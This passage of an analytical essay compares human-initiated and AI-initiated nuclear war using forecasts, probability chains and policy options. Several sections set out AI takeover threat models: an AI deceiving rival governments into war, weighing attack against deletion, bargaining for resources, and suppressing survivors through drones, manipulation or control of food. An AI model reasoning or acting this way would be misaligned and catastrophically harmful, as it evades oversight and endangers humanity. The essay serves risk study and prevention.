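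The deception would be harder to sustain as the war damaged communications and leaders began to rely on couriers or short radio messages. Leaders who discovered the deception would have a better reason to stop fighting than those in an ordinary war, because neither country had intended to attack the other. But they would first have to convince each other, and a government that had just lost several cities might dismiss talk of a rogue AI as an excuse.

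### Could people deter an AI or bargain with it?

Deterrence works when an attacker expects to lose something it values if it attacks and to keep it if it doesn't. Leaders value their own lives, their country and their hold on power. An AI could value hardware, electricity and the chance to pursue its goal, all of which people could threaten. But an AI with copies in many countries might not care much about losing even most of its data centres if the remaining copies could keep pursuing its goal.

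An AI that expected to stay hidden would have little reason to fear punishment, because people could not threaten an attacker they did not know existed. If two governments each believed that the other had started the war, they would threaten each other.

Deterrence would also fail if the AI had nothing to lose. Suppose it values taking power at 100 and being deleted at 0, and thinks an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success. Attacking is then worth 20, while waiting is worth 0 if developers are about to delete the AI anyway. Threatening to delete it after a failed attack would not change its choice.

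Developers might instead offer to let the AI keep running under restrictions, with some resources for its own goal. If the AI valued this at 30 and trusted the offer completely, it would prefer the deal to an attack. If it thought the developers might accept its cooperation and then delete it, it would prefer the deal only if it thought the chance that they would keep their word was above two-thirds.

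The developers, in turn, would worry that an AI that gained resources through a deal might use them to prepare a stronger attack, and nobody could be sure that a promise from one copy would bind the others. Rival states have inspectors, hotlines and decades of experience to help with such problems, but no comparable arrangements exist for an AI. Even asking for a deal would reveal that the AI's goals were not the ones its developers intended.

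The AI's goals would affect how much people would have to offer it. An AI that could achieve most of what it wanted with a modest supply of computers would be relatively easy to satisfy. One that wanted as much of everything as possible would accept a small share only while its chances of winning more were poor.

John Clark Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. He thinks that current AI systems usually defy people because they have slipped into a hallucinatory or openly malicious persona, and that future systems may do the same. An AI in such a state might attack even if doing so would bring great harm to itself. Some human leaders have also taken reckless risks, but they usually had generals and ministers who could argue with them, whereas copies of one AI might all make the same mistake.

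Deterring an AI therefore looks harder than deterring a government, but still possible. An AI that depended on the power grid and expected people to find out what it had done would have good reason not to start a war. Developers could strengthen that reason by watching for deception and by keeping their promises to AI systems.

### What could survivors of a human war recover?

The chance that a nuclear war started by people would kill everyone appears very small. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* puts it at 5.93×10⁻¹² a year, or about one in 170 billion. The writer is a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a global catastrophe, but gives the estimate as a personal view.

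The published estimate is much too precise. It assumes that if food production fell below survival needs, the chance of extinction would be one in a million, because mammal species typically last about a million years. One reader objected that this lifespan describes mammal species in general, not starving ones. Another reader pointed out that even a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is above one in 100,000 would make the average risk at least one in a million, about 170,000 times the published estimate.

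Critics who reject the number can still accept that extinction is unlikely. Shulman puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone will directly cause human extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1 per cent. He argues that the main reasons for preventing nuclear war should be the deaths and disruption it would cause.

Shulman argues more broadly that a civilisation can suffer lasting harm without extinction. A war that wrecked the current nuclear powers could end much of their cooperation and leave different governments in charge of the world. He gives the example of a war that destroys the NATO economies and their chip supply chains, so that China dominates the world just as somebody is about to build very powerful AI. He thinks this could greatly affect the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Such a war might also lead governments to release biological weapons when hospitals and laboratories were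 least able to respond.

None of this requires a severe nuclear winter, so it would be a danger even if Los Alamos were right about the smoke. But it requires several uncertain political steps. The ALLFED-related estimate's writer replied that researchers have done little work on how likely a permanent dictatorship is, or how much it would matter which country developed powerful AI first. That writer would not be surprised if the chance that nuclear war led to an AI-enforced dictatorship this century was below one in 100 million, whereas Shulman considers the possibility far from remote.

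Denkenberger's 2022 work estimates the lasting harm from a full-scale nuclear war. In one of its models, such a war reduces the value of humanity's long-term future by 24 per cent, and in another by 7 per cent. Both estimates depend heavily on judgement, since nobody can observe the long-term future of a civilisation that has been through such a war.

Survivors would have advantages over the first people to build an industrial society. They would know that electricity, vaccines and engines were possible, and they would have books, scrap metal and some working machines. They would have less coal and oil within easy reach, because earlier generations have used it up. This shortage would probably slow recovery rather than prevent it, since survivors could also use hydropower, wood and materials salvaged from cities.

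### What if the AI survived too?

After a nuclear war started by people, survivors would face hunger, cold and perhaps fighting among themselves. After one started by a hostile AI, they could also face an AI that tried to keep them weak. This may be the largest difference between the two kinds of war, because it could affect everyone who lived through the first few years.

An AI trying to cause extinction would need to keep killing for a long time. If one billion people survived the famine and the AI then halved their number every year, it would take about 18 years to reduce the population to 4,000. In practice, the killing would probably slow down as survivors hid or moved to remote places. The AI would also have to replace its chips as they wore out.

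According to The Sociable, RAND expected the infrastructure behind today's AI to fail after a sufficiently deadly pandemic. A large nuclear war would destroy equipment as well as kill workers. Follow-up attacks are therefore a serious danger only from an AI that no longer needs human workers.

To the combination of nuclear weapons and disease that RAND considered, Shulman adds drone swarms, which might kill people in bunkers.

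Preventing survivors from rebuilding would take much less effort than killing everyone. To challenge the AI, survivors would need power stations, large factories and long-distance communications, which are difficult to hide. An AI with a modest force of drones could destroy these facilities whenever people tried to rebuild them, while leaving villages alone. Humanity might then survive for centuries without regaining control.

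The AI might also gain control without fighting. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that an AI could manipulate what people read and watch until they no longer resisted, or steal money from banks and hire people to work for it. These methods could be harder to use after a nuclear war, because many news networks and banks would be gone and money might be worthless. But survivors might willingly obey an AI that could supply food, medicine and reliable information, especially if they blamed another country for the war.

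A permanent loss of control would leave people dependent on the AI's goals for as long as the AI lasted, whereas human dictators die and their successors sometimes change course. A comment on the same Existential Risk Observatory post claimed that an AI would then be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That goes too far, because machines wear out and rivals may appear.

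If the war shut down the AI's data centres and nobody could repair them, the AI would be a much smaller problem, and survivors would face roughly the same conditions as after a human war with the same targets. They might be safer from another attack by the AI than people were before the war, because the industry needed to rebuild it would be gone. They could still be in danger from the remaining nuclear weapons and from governments that never learned what had caused the war.

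### Could the AI feed the survivors?

An AI that needed workers would want to keep some people alive, but this would protect only a small share of the population. If it needed five million technicians, miners and drivers, and each had three dependents, it would have to feed 20 million people, or about one in 400 of those alive today. The fate of other survivors would depend on whether the AI cared about them, even slightly, or had another reason to help.

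Feeding people would be easiest after a mild or moderate nuclear autumn. In 2010 the world produced about 3,500 kilocalories of food per person per day, and Xia's team thought people needed 1,911. If the supply per person is about the same today and food were shared equally, production could fall by about 45 per cent before people had too little to eat. A 90 per cent fall would leave each person about 350 kilocalories a day, less than a fifth of what they need.

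Better distribution might therefore save the 2.5 billion people left without food in Xia's 47 Tg case, though it would not be enough at 150 Tg. An AI that controlled ships, farms and warehouses might distribute food better than frightened governments would. It could also choose not to, or use hunger to make people obey, so its motives could decide whether those people lived, even if the weapons and weather were the same.

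In the 150 Tg case, people would have to produce most of their food in new ways, such as from seaweed or microbes. They can prepare these methods before a war without AI's help, and the preparations would be useful whoever started it. A country that knew it could make more food would also have less reason to ban exports, so production and trade might succeed or fail together.

Most of these methods need electricity, equipment and transport, so people could lose them after a human war that destroyed industry, or after a war started by an AI that then attacked any surviving industry. Simple measures such as storing seeds and feeding grain to people instead of animals would be more reliable, but they would not replace several years of failed harvests.

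### Would deaths be either few or nearly total?

Levin expects a superintelligent AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of the population, a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny group surviving in zoo-like conditions, and an 8 per cent chance of something in between. The 63 per cent includes futures in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

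He expects people to fight back and either defeat the AI early or provoke it into exterminating them. He therefore sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions and then tolerates the survivors.

Levin also compares society to a system that limits damage until its defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army protects civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He thinks a hostile superintelligence would likewise do limited harm at first and then face almost no resistance.

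Levin's third argument is an analogy with plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only crashes within a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill around half of the passengers. Levin thinks that, similarly, only AIs within a narrow range of abilities and intentions would kill around half of humanity.

The comparison works poorly for nuclear war because people, unlike passengers in one aircraft, live in places that differ greatly in distance from targets, climate and food supplies. If everyone without food died, the smallest of the six wars in Xia's study would kill about 4 per cent of people and the largest about 85 per cent. All six would fall within the range that Levin considers unlikely.

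Levin's prediction of either few deaths or almost total extinction is more plausible for an AI that avoids nuclear war than for one that starts it. Levin could answer that the war would be only the first stage, and that the AI would then either lose or finish killing the survivors. But if the AI lost, the deaths from the war would still leave the total between those two extremes. If it won, it might leave the survivors alone because people without industry or advanced weapons would be little threat to it.

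## Which is more probable, and which would do more harm?

Human-initiated nuclear war looks more probable than AI-initiated nuclear war over the next twenty years, but any figure for the AI risk rests on assumptions. Forecasters and modellers have published estimates of the chance of nuclear war in general, but none of those discussed here separates out a war that a misaligned AI starts on purpose.

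### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance of nuclear war has always been the same, simple multiplication gives the odds of such a long peace, and of a war in the next two decades:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
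| 1% | 44% | 18% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 53% |

The last row comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in a given number of years, its yearly chance is probably below three divided by that number. The years without a nuclear war therefore make a yearly chance far above 3.7 per cent hard to believe. They are only weak evidence for 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent, because that many years without a war is only about twice as likely at the lower figure.

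The yearly chance of nuclear war was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in the mid-1990s. An average over both periods is a poor guide to a decade with new weapons and new rivalries.

### Counting near-misses

False alarms seem to provide much more data than wars. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984. It also describes an alarm in October 1960, when the American warning system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up its own echo from the Moon.

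The large number of alarms does not lower the upper limit on the yearly chance of war. None of the 1,152 alarms led to a launch, so by the rule of three the chance that any one of them would do so was probably below 0.26 per cent. At 144 alarms a year, that allows a yearly chance of war of up to about 38 per cent. Counting only the eight years without war gives the same limit, three divided by eight, because the number of alarms cancels out of the calculation.

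Near-misses help in estimating the risk of nuclear war only if somebody can separately judge how close each one came to causing it. Suppose there have been ten serious ones since 1945. If each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a war, the yearly risk has averaged about 1.2 per cent; if each had a 1 per cent chance, about 0.12 per cent. Historians can establish what happened in these incidents much more easily than they can estimate those chances.

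The same incidents can also support opposite conclusions, since in every near-miss something failed and something else worked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, an account of a 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that participants who gave near-misses more weight tended to forecast a higher nuclear risk. Some pointed out that other near-misses may still be secret.

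### A model of war by false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to calculate the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia by modelling its component parts. In such a war, one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

Their method, a fault tree, traces every path from a possible trigger to the disaster. IEET, a technology ethics institute, lists research rockets, faulty computer chips and wild animals among the triggers. The model then estimates how often each decision procedure would miss the mistake, with different inputs for calm periods and crises. As a simplified example, suppose there are 100 alarms a year, one in 1,000 convinces the officers who assess it, and leaders launch in response to one in 100 of those. The yearly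 chance of war is then 0.1 per cent.

The model's median result was about 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The top of the range fits the record badly. The model assumes that today's warning and launch procedures date from about 1975, and at 7 per cent a year the chance of fifty years without a nuclear war since then would be under 3 per cent. The top of the range is 350 times the bottom, mainly because outsiders have to guess how leaders would respond to a convincing alarm. Even the frequency of alarms is poorly known, and the paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) acknowledges that little public data exists.

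The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's post announcing the study, *New Paper*, warned that quoting a single yearly figure would give a false sense of precision. The model also covers only mistaken launches between two countries, so deliberate wars and wars involving the other seven nuclear states would add to the total.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large exercises. Its tournament, held from June to October 2022, included 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 experts in various fields, about a dozen of whom specialised in nuclear risk. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on the questions.

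| Exercise | Outcome caused by nuclear weapons | Deadline | Superforecasters' median | Nuclear experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2022 tournament | The same | 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% |
| 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |
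| 2024 survey | More than 10 million people die within five years | 2045 | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimates are hard to reconcile. In 2022, one group put the chance of a war that kills about 800 million people by 2050 at 1.83 per cent. Two years later, a different group put the chance of a war that kills at least 10 million by 2045 at only 1 per cent, although this should be more likely because it includes every larger war. The different forecasters and slightly earlier deadline may explain some of the gap, as may the timing of the 2022 forecasts, which were made in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But a gap this large suggests that the medians are accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

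Individual experts disagreed more than the medians suggest. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Spread evenly over the 21 years to 2045, the experts' median of 5 per cent is about 0.24 per cent a year, the superforecasters' 1 per cent is about 0.05 per cent, and 18.5 per cent is close to 1 per cent. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons*, which described the survey before publication, gave a yearly risk of about 0.092 per cent from a slightly different sample.

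A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent is therefore a fairly cautious illustration of the human risk, and the more worried quarter of experts put the chance at 1 per cent.

Tournament participants disagreed about which base rate to start from. Most counted no past nuclear catastrophes, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differed more on extinction than on catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute takes as a sign that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

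Past forecasts are of limited help in deciding whom to believe. Williams and colleagues report that 79 security specialists surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent. No attack happened, but if the estimate was right, that would still be the outcome four times out of five. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) collected forecasts from autumn 2022, when one group put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 per cent and another at 5 per cent. Russia did not, which counts slightly in favour of the lower figure.

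*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes such assessments as largely intuition, with answers ranging from zero to certainty. That is fair, but careful intuitive judgments made by 151 people over nine hours are still better evidence than one person's guess.

### Have events since 2024 changed the odds?

The 2024 survey is still the best available starting point. A Harvard Kennedy School seminar in October 2025 presented a median expert forecast of 5 per cent by 2045, but the figure appears to come from the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

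New START has since expired without a replacement. Williams and colleagues asked 25 experts how much a successor treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the median answer was 20 per cent. The same experts gave a successor only a 20 per cent chance, and the expiry date was fixed in advance, so their forecasts already allowed for a world without a treaty. Its end therefore does not imply a similar increase in risk.

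If the overall risk is 5 per cent, and 4 per cent with a new treaty, it must be about 5.25 per cent without one for the average to be 5 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different groups, and it leaves out any arms race that follows.

India and Pakistan fought a war in 2025, and the Arms Control Association writes that India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The median expert in the survey thought that a conflict between them with more than 500 deaths in a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 40 per cent, from 5 per cent to 7 per cent. The median superforecaster expected no change. Even if the 2025 war met that threshold, applying the full increase now would be too much, because the experts were imagining a war that might still escalate, and this one ended without nuclear use. It now bears on the risk only as evidence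 of how both governments might behave next time.

Nuclear risk can change too quickly in a crisis for a twenty-year forecast to reflect. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* reports that the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, produced estimates within 12 hours during the India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran crises. These estimates might help a government decide what to do that day, but they are of little use for estimating the average risk to 2045.

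The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would more than double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

### A chain of probabilities for an AI-initiated war

A misaligned AI would have to pass through several steps to cause a nuclear winter. The probabilities below are illustrations, chosen because they are easy to multiply, and cover the next twenty years:

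1. A misaligned AI attempts a takeover: 10 per cent.
2. It chooses nuclear war as part of the attempt: 10 per cent.
3. It succeeds in bringing about a launch: 10 per cent.
4. The war puts enough soot into the stratosphere for severe cooling: 50 per cent.

The first three steps give a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-initiated nuclear war, and adding the fourth gives a 0.05 per cent chance that such a war occurs and causes a nuclear winter. Over the same period, the chance of a human-initiated nuclear war is 2 per cent if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, and 18 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent. On these assumptions, a human-initiated war is 20 to 180 times as likely as an AI-initiated one.

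Human wars would also have to produce enough soot to cause nuclear winter, so the fourth step affects the ranking only if the two kinds of war differ in how likely they are to do so. They might differ, because many human wars would be small. If 30 per cent of human wars and 80 per cent of AI-initiated wars caused severe cooling, the chance of nuclear winter would be 0.6 per cent using the lower figure for human war and 0.08 per cent using the AI chain. Human war would then be 7.5 times as likely as AI to cause nuclear winter, down from a ratio of 20 for war itself.

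### What would reverse the ranking

Changing the probability of any single link would not reverse the ranking against the 2 per cent figure. Raising any one of the first three from 10 per cent to certainty raises the total to only 1 per cent. Someone could therefore be sure that an AI will attempt a takeover and still, without contradiction, expect people to start the next nuclear war.

Two links would have to rise for the AI chain to match 2 per cent. It would do so with a 50 per cent chance of an attempt and a 40 per cent chance of choosing war, if the launch stayed at 10 per cent. To match 18 per cent with three equal links, each would have to be about 56 per cent. Raising one link to certainty would be enough to match the superforecasters' 1 per cent.

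The chain also leaves out the number of attempts. If ten misaligned systems each attempted a takeover independently, and each had a 1 per cent chance of both choosing nuclear war and causing a launch, the chance of at least one war would be almost 10 per cent. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since people would probably shut down similar systems after the first one failed. But AI would most clearly become the larger nuclear danger if there were many poorly controlled systems.

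The multiplication also assumes that each percentage is estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. Multiplying averages that were estimated separately would understate the risk, because an AI would be more likely to choose nuclear war if it had a good chance of causing one. Suppose that half of the systems attempting a takeover have little influence over military information, with a 1 per cent chance of choosing war and a 1 per cent chance of causing it if they try. The other half are embedded in warning and intelligence systems, and both chances are 19 per cent. Each chance averages 10 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 1 per cent, but the chance of both steps happening is about 1.8 per cent.

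The links could also be negatively correlated, because the systems most able to cause a launch may have better ways to take power and so be less likely to choose war. If the capable half chose war only 1 per cent of the time but succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts, and the other half chose it 19 per cent of the time but succeeded in only 1 per cent, the chance of both steps would fall to 0.19 per cent. The same four numbers can therefore give results almost ten times apart. The argument that nuclear war suits desperate systems better than powerful ones supports the lower result.

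Human and AI risks may also rise together. The rapid progress that makes a takeover attempt more likely could also make governments fear that a rival's AI will soon disarm them. The Arms Control Association reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, both the first link and a war between frightened states should be more likely than when the Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament.

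### Which would do more harm?

Expected harm is probability multiplied by harm, so a war that is 20 times less likely than another does more expected harm only if it is more than 20 times worse. Whether it can be that much worse depends on which harms people count.

It is almost impossible for an AI-initiated nuclear war to kill 20 times as many people as the average human-initiated one. If the average human-initiated war killed one billion people, an AI-initiated war could kill at most about eight times as many, because the world has only about eight billion people. A 20-fold difference would be possible only if the average human-initiated war killed fewer than about 400 million.

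Extinction and lasting loss of control are both unlikely after a human war, so an AI-initiated war could be far worse on these two outcomes. Lasting loss of control here means that people permanently lose the power to decide their own future, whether to an AI or to a dictatorship. The table again uses illustrative numbers. The two middle columns show the harm if each kind of war happens, and the last three multiply that harm by the chance of the war over twenty years.

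| Measure | If people start the war | If a misaligned AI starts it | Expected: human war at 2% | Expected: human war at 18% | Expected: AI war at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 billion | 4 billion | 20 million | 180 million | 4 million |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 10% | 0.002% | 0.018% | 0.01% |
| Lasting loss of control | 1% | 50% | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.05% |

Human war ranks above AI-initiated war for deaths at both human probabilities, but for extinction and loss of control only at the higher one. The extinction result is particularly sensitive to the 0.1 per cent figure. Dividing the tournament's medians for 2100 suggests that once a nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of extinction is roughly 2 per cent (superforecasters) or 7 per cent (experts). Those figures would put human war above AI-initiated war for extinction too, though they seem high given how hard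 it would be to kill the last survivors.

The loss-of-control row may overstate the harm caused by the AI war. An AI capable of starting a nuclear war and then dominating the survivors might have taken power without one. In that case, the war would have caused the deaths but not the loss of control, which would have happened anyway.

People who agree on every estimate can still disagree about priorities. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study comparing skilled forecasters with nuclear experts, quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks accepted a small risk of disaster for the best chance of removing the missiles, while the doves accepted a lower chance of removing them to minimize the risk of nuclear war. Similarly, someone who wants to save the most lives in the next twenty years should usually worry more about nuclear war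 started by humans. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future could reasonably prioritize misaligned AI, especially since nine out of ten takeover attempts in the illustration don't involve nuclear war.

### Counting the same war twice

The forecasts above estimate the probability that nuclear weapons will kill a certain number of people, regardless of who starts the war, so they include a war that an AI caused by deception. Adding a separate AI figure to the experts' 5 per cent would count some wars twice. Nobody knows how many, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among the questions that participants left open.

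A similar mistake is possible when counting wars caused by bad AI advice. Guest, at Rethink Priorities, guesses that AI would raise the risk of nuclear war from 10 per cent to 13 per cent. The extra three percentage points represent wars that people start because of AI, so they belong in the human total. Listing 13 per cent for human war and another 3 per cent for "AI nuclear risk" would count them twice, giving 16 per cent. Moving them into the column for misaligned AI would avoid the double counting but attribute ordinary errors to hostile goals.

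The clearest rule is to classify each war by whether a misaligned AI intended it. Investigators might be unable to establish that after a real war, but forecasters can define their questions this way in advance. They could then ask separately how much AI contributed to the wars classified as human.

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from AI takeover already includes deaths from any nuclear war that is part of the takeover, so adding it to a general forecast of nuclear deaths would count those deaths twice.

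### What would reduce each risk

Williams and colleagues asked how much several policies would reduce the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and how likely governments were to adopt them. The table gives the median answers.

| Measure | Reduction in risk: experts | Reduction in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
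| Fail-safe reviews in every nuclear state | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Shared limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |

The last two measures were treaties, one banning nuclear tests and the other banning the production of material for nuclear weapons. The median expert thought all six measures together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would reduce it by 42 per cent.

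The study did not cover a misaligned AI, but most of these measures would also hinder one. A communications network would let a leader who saw incoming missiles on a screen ask the supposed attacker directly whether they were real. Some participants worried that states would ignore the network or use it to spread false information. An AI that could imitate a leader would make false information a worse problem, so the network would need a way to verify who was speaking without relying on AI.

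Only one of the six measures, the limits on AI, deals with misalignment directly. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would jointly assess AI models before using them in nuclear command, and would ban the riskiest uses. The assessment would cover error rates, transparency, vulnerability to cyberattack, and how well a model's goals match its users' intentions. That last test will be only as good as the methods for detecting hidden goals, which is one reason the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) recommends that senior decision makers work with AI safety researchers on nuclear command systems.

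Requiring several people to approve a launch would make deception harder. But 8 per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk of catastrophe, because it might slow a response and weaken deterrence.

Longer decision times would help against false alarms whether a fault or an AI caused them. The Arms Control Association wants slower retaliation, and it also wants nuclear states to agree that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Such an agreement might stop a leader from striking first because of misleading intelligence. The survey gives some reason to doubt this, since most participants thought an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first would make no difference to the risk. Physical changes that make a quick launch impossible would be harder to reverse in a crisis than a promise.

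Smaller arsenals could limit the damage from either kind of war, depending on which weapons governments removed. In the National Academies' scenario for a war between the United States and Russia, eliminating the 1,600 warheads that land outside urban areas would save many lives but would hardly reduce the smoke from cities. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* notes that analysts often do not know whether a cut in arsenals would help or hurt overall. A much smaller force might be easier to destroy in a surprise attack, which could push its owner to fire early. Cuts avoid most of this problem if they leave each side with weapons that can survive an attack.

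AI safety work mainly lowers the chance that an AI attempts a takeover. In the illustration, halving that chance would cut the risk of AI-initiated nuclear war by 0.05 percentage points. The superforecasters' median estimate was that fail-safe reviews would cut the human risk by a tenth. If that risk is 2 per cent, the reviews would remove 0.2 points, four times as much. Someone concerned only with nuclear war would therefore start with the nuclear measures. But AI safety work would also prevent takeovers by other routes, which nuclear policy could not.
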